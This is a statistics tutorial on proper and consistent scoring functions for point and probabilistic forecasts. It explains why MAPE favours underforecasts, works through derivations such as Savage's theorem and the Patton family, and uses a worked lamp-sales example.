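# Proper scoring rules for point predictions, and why mean absolute percentage error can mislead model comparisons

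## Point forecasts, predictive distributions and error measures

A point forecast is a single number given as the prediction of an uncertain quantity, such as next month's sales of a product or tomorrow's electricity load. Companies, weather services and researchers compare forecasting methods by their average error over many cases, and they can measure error in several ways. The absolute error is the distance between forecast and outcome, and the squared error is the square of that distance. The absolute percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, so a miss of 10 units on sales of 100 counts as 10 per cent. Its average over many cases, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), has long been popular in business.

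Two models can rank differently when an analyst switches from one of these averages to another. According to Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, using MAPE to choose among competing methods systematically favors those whose predictions are too low. Explaining this bias requires a few ideas from probability.

### The distribution behind the number

Take an invented shop that wants to forecast next month's sales of a garden lamp. The owner cannot know the figure, but past months suggest which figures are likely:

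| Units sold | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

A table like this, which gives a probability for every possible outcome, is a predictive distribution. (The 300 stands for the occasional month when a hotel places a bulk order.) Most real quantities can take far more than five values, so a curve replaces the table, but the argument stays the same.

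The mean of the distribution is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, which here is 10 + 12 + 20 + 24 + 30 = 96 units. The median is a value that the outcome has at least an even chance of being at or below, and at least an even chance of being at or above. Sales are at most 60 with probability 45 per cent and at most 80 with probability 70 per cent, so the median is 80. A quantile generalises the median to other probability levels. The 80 per cent quantile is the smallest number that sales will stay at or below with a probability of at least 80 per cent, which for the lamp is 120.

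The mean lies 16 units above the median because the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of rare, large outcomes and no matching tail on the left. If the bulk order were for 600 lamps instead of 300, the mean would rise to 126 and the median would stay at 80. In a symmetric distribution, such as the bell curve, the mean and median coincide, which removes much of the trouble with error measures. Sales and costs are seldom symmetric, because they cannot fall below zero but occasionally run very high.

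A point forecast compresses all of this into one number, so the forecaster has to decide what to keep. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, argues that some distribution, perhaps only an implicit one, underlies the number even when the forecaster never writes down any probabilities. For the lamp, 96 and 80 are both defensible forecasts, and a shop that especially wants to avoid running out might plan on 120.

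Users are rarely told which feature of the predictive distribution a point forecast represents. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) observed that people sometimes presume point forecasts are means, although the forecasters were asked only for a "best prediction" and nobody defined "best". Some may report means, others medians, and others a quantile that suits their own loss function. Gneiting (2010) quotes the passage at length in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*.

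Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against your better judgment?*, surveyed 120 company forecasters, most of them in the United States, and asked whether they adjusted their forecasts to reflect the relative benefits of forecasting too high and too low. Of those who answered, 62.7 per cent said yes. Fildes and Goodwin think this confuses the forecast with the plan. A firm may forecast sales of 106 units and still decide to stock 116, because an empty shelf costs it more than a spare unit does. If it records only the 116 and later scores that number as the forecast, it will conclude that its forecaster is biased.

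### Four averages on one table

A scoring function $S(x, y)$ is a rule that assigns a penalty to the point forecast $x$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast usually costs nothing. To grade a forecaster over $n$ cases, the analyst averages the penalties:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x_i, y_i)$$

The common error measures differ only in the function that goes into this formula:

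$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |x_i - y_i| \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{|x_i - y_i|}{y_i}$$

MSE is the mean squared error and MAE is the mean absolute error. The MSE of a sales forecast is in squared units or squared dollars, which are hard to interpret, so the root mean squared error (RMSE) is often reported to return to the original units. MSE and RMSE always rank models the same way on the same cases. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides by the outcomes, so they must be above zero.

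Suppose the lamp shop has made five monthly forecasts and now knows what it sold:

| Month | Forecast | Sold | Absolute error | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 625 | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 400 | 20% |
| 4 | 90 | 150 | 60 | 3,600 | 40% |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 50% |
| Average | | | MAE 29 | MSE 1,085 | MAPE 31% |

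The RMSE is the square root of 1,085, or about 32.9 units.

The four figures summarise the same five misses but weight them differently. Month 4, the worst miss in units, supplies two thirds of the total squared error, 41 per cent of the total absolute error and only 26 per cent of the total percentage error. The month 5 miss of 20 units is as small as any in the table and makes up 7 per cent of the squared error, but sales that month were so low that it contributes most to the MAPE, at 32 per cent. A manager who wants to improve the MSE should therefore look into month 4, but one whose bonus depends on MAPE should look into month 5.

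A single large miss can raise mean squared error (MSE) much more than mean absolute error (MAE). *Error measures*, a chapter of an open textbook by Stephan Kolassa, Bahman Rostami-Tabar and Enno Siemsen, gives an example in which actual demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. MAE and MSE both equal 1. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the MSE to 9. Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on whether the unusual month matters to the business.

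### Who uses which measure

Academic researchers have mostly preferred squared error. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology and found 208 papers that graded forecasts by an average score. He counted 177 that used squared error, 51 that used absolute error and 17 that used absolute percentage error. Thirteen of those 17 appeared in the two forecasting journals, which are also the closest to business practice.

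In companies the order is different. Gneiting also brings together four surveys of practitioners, of which the oldest is Carbone and Armstrong (1982), in *Evaluation of Extrapolative Forecasting Methods*, and the newest is Fildes and Goodwin's. The figures are the percentages of respondents who named each measure:

| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
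| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

In the three surveys from 1995 to 2007, 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used the percentage error, and 6 to 10 per cent used squared error. Gneiting suggests that the percentage error may be popular because business forecasts mostly concern demand, sales and costs, which are never negative. Percentages are also easy to understand, and they let a firm compare forecast errors for products that sell in dozens and products that sell in thousands.

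The jump between the first row and the second is probably smaller than it looks. Carbone and Armstrong handed out blank sheets at a conference in Quebec City and asked people which criteria *should* count in judging a forecasting method. Of the 75 practitioners whose replies they kept, 20 wrote down mean squared error, 7 wrote down MAPE, and 14 mentioned accuracy without naming a measure. Fildes and Goodwin instead gave their respondents a list of measures and asked which ones they used. A list reminds people of measures they might otherwise leave out, and Carbone and Armstrong themselves wondered whether a closed question would have produced the same answers. Conference delegates are also not a random sample of forecasters, and Fildes and Goodwin suspect that theirs were more receptive to good practice than most. Even so, a quarter of those delegates named no error measure.

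The newest of these surveys is nineteen years old, but they agree with what specialists were reporting at the time. Kolassa (2008), who then worked for a Swiss firm that supplied automatic forecasts to retailers, called MAPE "certainly the most common measure used in sales forecasting", and the published accuracy surveys he examined reported their results as MAPEs or a very similar measure.

There is no comparable count for the present, but MAPE is still in use as one of several measures in forecasting benchmarks. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a live benchmark for time-series foundation models, which are large models that train on many data series and then forecast new ones without further training. Its leaderboard ranks twelve models by RMSE, by MAPE and by a third score for whole distributions, and it restricts MAPE to data that stay well away from zero. The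 paper also lists the metrics of eleven earlier benchmarks. Two of them, BasicTS and GIFT-Eval, use plain MAPE, and six use the mean absolute scaled error, which compares a model's error with that of a naive forecast.

Applied papers are less selective about error measures. *Daily Emergency Call Volume Forecasting using Univariate and Multivariate TimeGPT* (2026) reports MAPE alongside MAE and RMSE, with the usual remark that a lower percentage means a more accurate forecast. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) uses the same three measures and sets a small minimum for the MAPE denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's TimesFM-3 with classical methods, reports its MAPE results in the supporting information.

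### Realised and expected scores

The lamp shop's MAPE of 31 per cent is a realised score: an average over five outcomes that happened to occur. Had customers behaved a little differently, the same forecasts would have earned another figure. The expected score takes luck out. It is the average penalty for a forecast $x$ under a whole distribution $F$, with every possible outcome weighted by its probability:

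$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(x, Y) = \sum_{y} p(y)\, S(x, y)$$

Here $Y$ is the uncertain outcome and $p(y)$ the probability that it equals $y$; for a continuous quantity an integral replaces the sum.

A fair die, whose distribution is known, illustrates the difference between expected and realised scores. Suppose the forecast is the average roll, 3.5. A roll of one gives a percentage error of 250 per cent, a two gives 75 per cent, and the faces from three to six give 17, 12.5, 30 and 42 per cent. Each face has a probability of one sixth, so the expected score is 71 per cent, the value in *Error measures*. If four rolls give 4, 6, 3 and 5, the realised MAPE is 25 per cent and the forecast looks accurate. If they give 1, 4, 2 and 1, the same forecast has a realised MAPE of 147 per cent.

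Over thousands of rolls, the realised average settles near 71 per cent. Test sets should be large because the worse of two models can score better by chance on a short one. But a larger test set only brings the average closer to the expected value of the penalty the analyst chose. If that penalty favours the wrong number, more data will make the wrong model ranking more likely.

Outside the casino, nobody knows the true distribution of sales, and it changes from month to month, so nobody can calculate a forecast's true expected score. Expected scores are still useful for reasoning about forecasts. For a given distribution, the single number with the lowest expected penalty is called the optimal point forecast, and a forecaster who believes in the distribution and knows how the grading works ought to report it. Because the optimal forecast depends on the penalty, the benchmark software from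 Wen and colleagues submits each model's mean forecast for grading by RMSE and its median forecast for grading by MAPE.

In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) draws a series from a right-skewed log-normal distribution and supposes that the forecaster knows the distribution exactly, so there is no estimation error or model misspecification. The forecast that minimises the expected squared error is about 4.5. For the absolute error it is about 2.5, and for the absolute percentage error it is about 1. Each is the best forecast under its own error measure, but a user who planned next year's purchases on the last would run out of stock early in the year. Before trusting a ranking of models, readers therefore need to know which forecast minimises the average error used to rank them.

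## What makes a score proper

A forecaster who knows how she is scored can sometimes improve her score by reporting something she does not believe. Suppose a meteorologist thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent. Her employer counts rain as 1 and a dry day as 0, and her penalty is the distance between the outcome and the probability she states. If she states 0.7, her penalty is 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it stays dry, which averages 0.42. If she states 1, her penalty is 0 when it rains and 1 when it stays dry, which averages 0.30, so she does best by forecasting certain rain.

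According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier (1950) was the first to look for a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly. McCarthy (1956) was the first to state the general condition clearly.

### The condition for honest reporting

A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(F, y)$ to a whole predictive distribution $F$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $F$ be the distribution the forecaster believes in, and $G$ any other distribution she might report. The rule is proper if, for every $F$ and $G$,

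$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(F, Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(G, Y)$$

Both sides weight the outcomes by $F$ because it gives the probabilities she assigns to them. The left side is her expected penalty for reporting her belief, and the right side is her expected penalty for reporting $G$ instead. When the inequality holds, no false report can lower her expected penalty. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $G = F$, so that every false report raises her expected penalty.

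The grader does not need to know what the forecaster believes, since the inequality holds for every possible belief. It also applies to models, so if $F$ is the true distribution, a model that issues $F$ will, over many cases, score at least as well as any rival. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) reports a broad consensus across disciplines that scoring rules should be proper.

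Propriety has limits. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two imperfect models can swap ranks when the analyst changes from one proper rule to another, even with unlimited data. Propriety also concerns average penalties, which are not always what a forecaster cares about. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, a guide for actuaries, warn that contests rewarding only the winner generally do not encourage truthful forecasts. A contestant may have a better chance of winning with a bold forecast than with an honest one.

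### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the CRPS

For a yes/no event, the Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$S(p, y) = (p - y)^2$$

The logarithmic score is $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome. The table shows the meteorologist's expected penalty for four reports when she believes the probability is 70 per cent.

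| Stated probability of rain | Distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If a forecaster believes the probability of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, the expected score for a report $p$ is $0.21 + (p - 0.7)^2$, so any report other than 0.7 raises it. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at 0.7, but its penalty for false certainty is much larger. A forecaster who rules out a dry day and then sees one receives an infinite penalty. Both rules are strictly proper because the expected score is lowest only when the forecaster reports the probability they believe.

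The distance penalty is improper. For a yes/no event, it is equivalent to the linear score, which rates a forecast in proportion to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The linear score is also improper for continuous quantities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a standard bell curve, centred on 0, scores higher on average by reporting that it will fall in a narrow band around 0 than by reporting the curve itself.

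The logarithmic score extends to continuous quantities if the probability density at the outcome replaces the probability. It ignores how close the rest of the distribution came. If the lamp shop sells 80 units, its predictive distribution, which gave 80 a probability of 25 per cent, has a penalty of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The penalty would be the same if the other 75 per cent had all been on 300 units. In sales forecasting a near miss is usually worth something, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes it into account:

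$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Here $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome $y$ will be at most $x$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ equals 1 if $y$ is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $x$, the squared term is therefore a Brier score for the yes/no event "sales will be at most $x$", and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds.

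For the lamp, the forecast probability of selling at most $x$ units is 0.25 for thresholds from 40 up to 60, then 0.45 up to 80, 0.70 up to 120 and 0.90 up to 300. If the shop sells 80, the CRPS is 20 × 0.25² + 20 × 0.45² + 40 × 0.30² + 180 × 0.10² = 10.7 lamps, in the same unit as the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the CRPS reduces to the absolute error when the forecaster puts all the probability on one number, so an analyst can compare a point forecast and a full distribution on the same scale. Averaged over the lamp's possible outcomes, the point forecast 80 has an absolute error of 44, and no other single number does better. The full distribution has an average CRPS of 33.3, which is lower because the distribution includes information that a single number can't, such as the one-in-ten chance of a bulk order.

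The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Waghmare and Ziegel call it the most popular scoring rule in meteorology for numerical quantities.

Adding the forecast variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance from the mean $\mu$, to the squared error gives an improper score, $(y - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$, though it seems to penalise both inaccuracy and vagueness. For the lamp, the mean is 96 and the variance is 5,384, so an honest report has an expected penalty of 5,384 + 5,384 = 10,768. A forecaster who claims to be certain of 96 halves that penalty. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, concludes that this score rewards a forecaster for understating her uncertainty. He recommends the Dawid–Sebastiani score, $(y - \mu)^2/\sigma^2 + \log \sigma^2$, which is proper and just as easy to calculate. Under this score, a claim of near certainty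 makes the first term very large if the outcome differs from the forecast.

### Point forecasts need a target

An honest forecast is harder to define when it is a single number, because the lamp's mean of 96 and its median of 80 are both defensible. The grader has to say which feature of the distribution to report. Murphy and Daan (1985), writing about weather forecasts, called such an instruction a directive. They argued that if the directive is to forecast the mean, mean squared error is an appropriate measure because forecasting the mean minimises it.

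Statisticians call a feature of this kind a functional: a rule $T$ that turns a distribution $F$ into a number $T(F)$, such as the mean, the median or the 80 per cent quantile. A scoring function is consistent for the functional $T$ if, for every distribution $F$ under consideration and every possible report $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_F\, S(T(F), Y) \le \mathbb{E}_F\, S(x, Y)$$

A consistent score is strictly consistent if only $T(F)$ minimizes the expected score. A median can be a range of numbers, in which case every number in the range must do so. The inequality has the same form as the one for proper rules, but the honest report is now the requested feature of the forecaster's distribution. Fissler and colleagues compare a strictly consistent score to a "truth serum".

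The lamp shows how much depends on the functional:

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 (mean) | 5,384 | 50.4 |
| 80 (median) | 5,640 | 44.0 |

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. A forecaster who reports the mean does well under squared error, but their absolute error is about 15 per cent higher than necessary. Gneiting stresses that consistency makes sense only relative to a fixed functional, such as the mean or median.

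Whether a score is strictly consistent also depends on the class of distributions. If the outcome has infinite variance, as some very heavy-tailed losses can, every report has an infinite expected squared error. The mean then ties with every other report, so squared error is consistent for the mean but not strictly consistent.

A functional is elicitable if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. Gneiting traces the idea to unpublished work by Osband (1985) and the term to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008). The definition requires strict consistency because, as Brehmer (2017) notes in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, a constant score is consistent for any functional. If every forecast scores 5 whatever happens, every report does as well as the right one, so the score is useless for comparing forecasters.

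### From a target to a score, and back

By Gneiting's duality theorem, a scoring function is consistent for a functional if and only if that functional gives an optimal point forecast under the scoring function, whatever the distribution. The result follows directly from the definitions, but Gneiting thought in 2010 that it was not widely appreciated.

An analyst can start from either the quantity to be forecast or the score. A firm that wants forecasts of mean sales should choose a score whose expected value the mean minimises. A firm that already grades its forecasters by a particular score can work out which number minimises the expected value of that score, and so learn which quantity it has been rewarding them for reporting. For the absolute percentage error, that number is neither the mean nor the ordinary median.

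Weather services and developers of machine-learning weather models often grade rainfall forecasts by the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), which is designed so that every constant forecast does equally well when rainfall follows the local climate. Taggart and Loveday found that the optimal single-valued forecast under SEEPS and related scores depends on the local climate as well as on the predictive distribution. For the same predictive distribution, the optimal forecast under SEEPS can be much wetter in a dry climate than in a wet one. A model tuned to SEEPS may therefore get a better score without any better information about tomorrow's rain.

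### In what sense squared error is proper

Gneiting also shows that every consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule. The forecaster reports a whole distribution $F$, the grader computes the functional $T(F)$, and the penalty is the score of that number:

$$S^*(F, y) = S(T(F), y)$$

If the forecaster reports $G$ instead of her belief $F$, the grader scores the number $T(G)$. Consistency implies that no number has a lower expected score under $F$ than $T(F)$, so the score is proper. This is a special case of a more general construction. According to *Proper local scoring rules* (2011), any decision problem generates a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the loss from taking the best action under the reported distribution.

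For squared error and the mean, the result is a proper rule that is not strictly proper. Lindgren writes its expected value as

$$\sigma_F^2 + (\mu_G - \mu_F)^2$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ and $\mu_F$ are the variance and mean of the true distribution and $\mu_G$ is the mean of the reported one. Only the reported mean appears in it. A forecaster who issues the lamp's full table and one who is certain of selling exactly 96 units will have the same squared error every month, although the second is badly wrong about the risk of a bulk order. The CRPS separates the two, with an average of 33.3 for the first and 50.4 for the second.

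"Squared error is proper" is shorthand for "squared error is consistent for the mean". Lindgren is more explicit and calls it proper "targeting the expectation". Gneiting lists several papers that use "proper scoring rules" for quantile forecasts, where he would use "consistent scoring functions". *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) uses "consistent" as the general term and treats proper rules as the special case in which the target is the entire distribution.

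Whether the absolute error $|x - y|$ gives a proper rule depends on how the grader gets the number $x$ from a distribution. The rule is proper if $x$ is the median and improper if $x$ is the mean, and Lindgren observes that many applied papers do score predictive means by absolute error. In the lamp example, scoring means this way favors the worse model. A forecaster with the correct distribution submits its mean, 96, and has an expected absolute error of 50.4. A rival who wrongly believes that sales in a bulk-order month reach only 140 units, and is otherwise correct, submits a mean of 80 and has an expected error of 44.

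Lindgren does not expect this to be a major problem in general because the mean and median are often close, but they can be further apart for skewed quantities such as sales.

### Targets that no score can reward

The mean and the quantiles, including the median, are elicitable under mild conditions, meaning that for each there is a scoring function whose expected penalty is always lowest when the forecaster reports the true value and only then. No such function exists for the variance.

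An elicitable functional must have convex level sets, a condition that goes back to Osband. This means that if two distributions $F_0$ and $F_1$ share the same value $t$ of the functional, any mixture of them must also have the value $t$. The expected score of a report under a mixture is the weighted average of its expected scores under $F_0$ and $F_1$, so if $t$ is the best report under both, it is also the best report under the mixture.

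The variance fails this test. If sales are certain to be 60, their variance is 0, and the same is true if they are certain to be 120. If a coin toss decides between 60 and 120, the mean is 90 and the variance is 30² = 900. But any score that made 0 the best report in both certain cases would also make 0 a best report for the coin toss.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, fails for the same reason. Financial firms use it to measure risk: it is the average loss in the worst cases, for instance in the worst 10 per cent. Gneiting's proof that it is not elicitable rests on a pair of distributions like the following, with losses in millions:

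| Distribution | Possible losses and their probabilities | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 (90%), 20 (5%), 60 (5%) | 40 |
| Second | 30 (90%), 40 (10%) | 40 |
| Equal mixture | 10 (45%), 20 (2.5%), 30 (45%), 40 (5%), 60 (2.5%) | 42.5 |

In the mixture, the worst 10 per cent is made up of the 60s, the 40s and a small share of the 30s, and it averages 42.5. Gneiting concluded that it was unclear how to compare forecasts of this measure, and suggested that this might partly explain why so few researchers had tried.

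Convex level sets do not always guarantee that a score exists. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) gives the mode, the most likely value, as a counterexample. Gneiting had left open whether the mode is elicitable, and Heinrich (2014) showed that in general it is not for continuous quantities.

The variance and CVaR each become elicitable when the forecaster reports a second number alongside them. The variance equals the mean of $Y^2$ minus the square of the mean of $Y$, and an analyst can score forecasts of those two means together. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) uses this relation to show that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair. Fissler and Ziegel proved a similar result for CVaR paired with the quantile at which the tail begins.

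## Why squared error rewards the mean

For the lamp shop, forecasting the mean, 96 units, gave a lower expected squared error than forecasting the median, 80. The mean minimizes expected squared error for every distribution with a finite variance.

Write $\mu$ for the mean of the outcome $Y$, and $x$ for the forecast. The error splits into the distance from the outcome to the mean and the distance from the mean to the forecast:

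$$Y - x = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - x)$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(Y - x)^2 = (Y - \mu)^2 + 2(\mu - x)(Y - \mu) + (\mu - x)^2$$

Now average each term over the possible outcomes. The first becomes the variance of $Y$. In the middle term, $\mu - x$ is a fixed number and $Y - \mu$ averages zero, so the term vanishes. The last term does not involve $Y$ and stays as it is. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(Y - x)^2 = \text{Var}(Y) + (x - \mu)^2$$

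No forecast can change the variance, and the second term is zero only when $x = \mu$, so the mean is the only optimal point forecast. For the lamp, a forecast of 80 has an expected squared error of 5,384 + 16² = 5,640. A forecast of 112 has the same expected squared error because it is also 16 units from the mean.

Most of that 5,640 is variance. A forecast of 80 is 17 per cent below the mean, but its expected squared error is only 5 per cent higher than the minimum. Two models with nearly equal MSEs can therefore differ substantially in how close they come to the mean. The difference between the MSEs is more informative than their ratio because subtraction cancels the variance.

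### Forecasts that use inputs

Most models forecast from inputs, such as the season or the price. Suppose the hotel tells the lamp shop at the start of each month whether it will place its bulk order. In a bulk-order month the shop sells 300 lamps. In the other months the mean is 66/0.9, or about 73.3. The identity holds separately for each kind of month, and averaging over both gives, for any model $m$ that forecasts $m(Z)$ from the inputs $Z$,

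$$\mathbb{E}(Y - m(Z))^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\text{Var}(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big(m(Z) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]\big)^2$$

Under squared error, the best model forecasts the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]$, which is the mean outcome among cases with the same inputs. As Fissler and colleagues explain, a model that minimises the expected penalty for each value of the inputs also minimises it overall.

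The shop's best forecasts are thus 300 and 73.3, which reduce the expected squared error from 5,384 to 760. This 760 is the first term on the right. It is the same for every model whose only input is the hotel's message, and no such model can have a lower expected squared error. If one of these models has an expected squared error of 900, the root mean square difference between its forecasts and the conditional mean is √(900 − 760) = √140, or about 12 lamps.

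### The median and the quantiles

Raising a forecast by one unit increases the absolute error by one unit if the outcome is at or below the old forecast, and reduces it by one unit if the outcome is at or above the new one. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than at or below it, so the best forecast is the median, where the probabilities on either side balance. For the lamp, moving from 80 to 81 adds 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.4 to the expected absolute error, and moving from 80 to 79 adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The size of the bulk order doesn't affect this calculation, but it would under squared error, where the penalty gets steeper as the distance to the outcome grows.

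The pinball loss charges different rates for forecasting too low and too high. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, each unit of shortfall costs $\alpha$ and each unit of excess costs $1 - \alpha$:

$$S_\alpha(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } y > x \\ (1 - \alpha)(x - y) & \text{if } y \le x \end{cases}$$

At the best forecast, the expected increase and decrease in loss from a small move are equal, so $(1 - \alpha)\,P(Y \le x) = \alpha\,P(Y > x)$, which simplifies to $P(Y \le x) = \alpha$. The optimal forecast is therefore the $\alpha$-quantile. For a distribution with jumps, like the lamp's, this is the smallest $x$ at which $P(Y \le x)$ reaches $\alpha$ or more. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the quantile is the median.

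Suppose the lamp shop loses 4 dollars in profit for every lamp it is short and 1 dollar for every lamp left over. These costs are five times the pinball loss at $\alpha = 0.8$, and the 80 per cent quantile of demand is 120 lamps. Stocking 120 lamps costs the shop 114 dollars a month on average, compared with 126 dollars for stocking the mean and 134 for the median.

### Every score whose target is the mean

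Squared error is only one of infinitely many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Savage (1971) identified them all. His theorem concerns convex functions, whose graphs curve upwards or run straight. Under mild conditions, the scores consistent for the mean are exactly those that an analyst can build from some convex function $\phi$ by the formula

$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x)$$

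Statisticians call these scores Bregman functions. In Gneiting's version, the score must never be negative, must equal zero for a perfect forecast, and must vary smoothly with the forecast except possibly where forecast and outcome coincide. If $\phi$ is strictly convex, the score is strictly consistent for every distribution in which $Y$ and $\phi(Y)$ have finite means. Gneiting also notes that Keynes derived the same formula in 1911 while identifying the probability distributions for which the most probable value is the arithmetic mean.

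Geometrically, the score is the height of the curve $\phi$ above its tangent at the forecast $x$, measured at the outcome $y$. This height is never negative because a convex curve never falls below its tangent. With $\phi(t) = t^2$, the height is $y^2 - x^2 - 2x(y - x)$, which equals $(y - x)^2$.

To see why the mean is optimal, note where the outcome enters the formula. It appears in $\phi(y)$, which no forecast can change, and in $y - x$, multiplied by a number that depends on the forecast alone. Averaging over outcomes turns that second $y$ into $\mu$, and rearranging gives an identity that Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, uses for any Bregman loss:

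$$\mathbb{E}\,S(x, Y) = \mathbb{E}\,S(\mu, Y) + S(x, \mu)$$

This is the variance identity with a general score in place of the square. The first term is the penalty that even the best forecast incurs, and the second is the penalty for forecasting a value other than the mean.

Savage's theorem also rules out every other smooth score. To see why, suppose the outcome is $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise. If the mean $x$ is the best forecast, the expected score has zero slope there, so $p\,S'(x, a) + (1 - p)\,S'(x, b) = 0$, where $S'$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the forecast. By the definition of the mean, $p\,(x - a) + (1 - p)(x - b) = 0$ as well. Both equations can hold for all $a$ and $b$ only if $S'(x, y) = h(x)(x - y)$, where $h$ depends only on the forecast. Integrating over $x$ gives a Bregman function with $\phi'' = h$. An analyst who wants forecasts of the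 mean can therefore choose only how heavily errors count at each level of the forecast.

For positive quantities such as sales, Patton proposed a family with one parameter, $b$:

$$S_b(x, y) = \frac{y^b - x^b}{b(b - 1)} - \frac{x^{b-1}(y - x)}{b - 1}$$

At $b = 2$ the formula gives half the squared error. At $b = 1$ and $b = 0$ it divides by zero, but it has limits there. The limit at $b = 1$ is a score related to the Poisson distribution for counts, and the limit at $b = 0$ is known as QLIKE. The table gives the expected values of these scores for three forecasts of lamp sales.

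| Score | Formula | Forecast 80 | Forecast 96 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(y - x)^2$ | 5,640 | 5,384 | 5,960 |
| Poisson-type | $y \log(y/x) - y + x$ | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| QLIKE | $y/x - \log(y/x) - 1$ | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.223 |

Forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected score in every row. The scores differ in how they respond to a change of units. If the shop counts lamps in pairs, the squared error falls to a quarter, the Poisson-type score halves and QLIKE stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. For positive quantities, the Patton family contains, up to constant multiples, every Bregman function that is multiplied by a constant when the units change.

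QLIKE is therefore scale-free and still consistent for the mean, so an analyst can compare products of very different sizes and keep the mean as the target. It requires positive forecasts and outcomes. It is also asymmetric, with a loss of 0.31 for a forecast of half the outcome and 0.19 for a forecast of twice the outcome. This asymmetry does not push the best forecast above the mean. Squared error is the only symmetric Bregman function, so all the others penalise errors in the two directions unequally, and the mean still minimises their expected loss.

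Economists use QLIKE mainly to compare forecasts of volatility (the variance of financial returns). Actuaries use twice the same function and call it the Gamma deviance. Fissler and colleagues applied it to about 82,000 workers' compensation claims, where a few very large claims pull the mean far above the median. One of their models minimised squared error on the logarithms of the claims, and they converted its predictions back to money. This targets the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean for any outcome that varies. On test data the model scored 11.8, much worse than the 5.04 for predicting the same amount for every claim. After they applied a correction factor to remove the bias, the score fell to 3.83, slightly better than a Poisson regression at 3.95. The model had distinguished large claims from small ones well, but its predictions were too low.

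### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score does not separate these two qualities. Murphy (1973), working on weather forecasts, split the squared error into parts that do, and later authors extended the method to other scores:

$$\text{score} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{discrimination} + \text{miscalibration}$$

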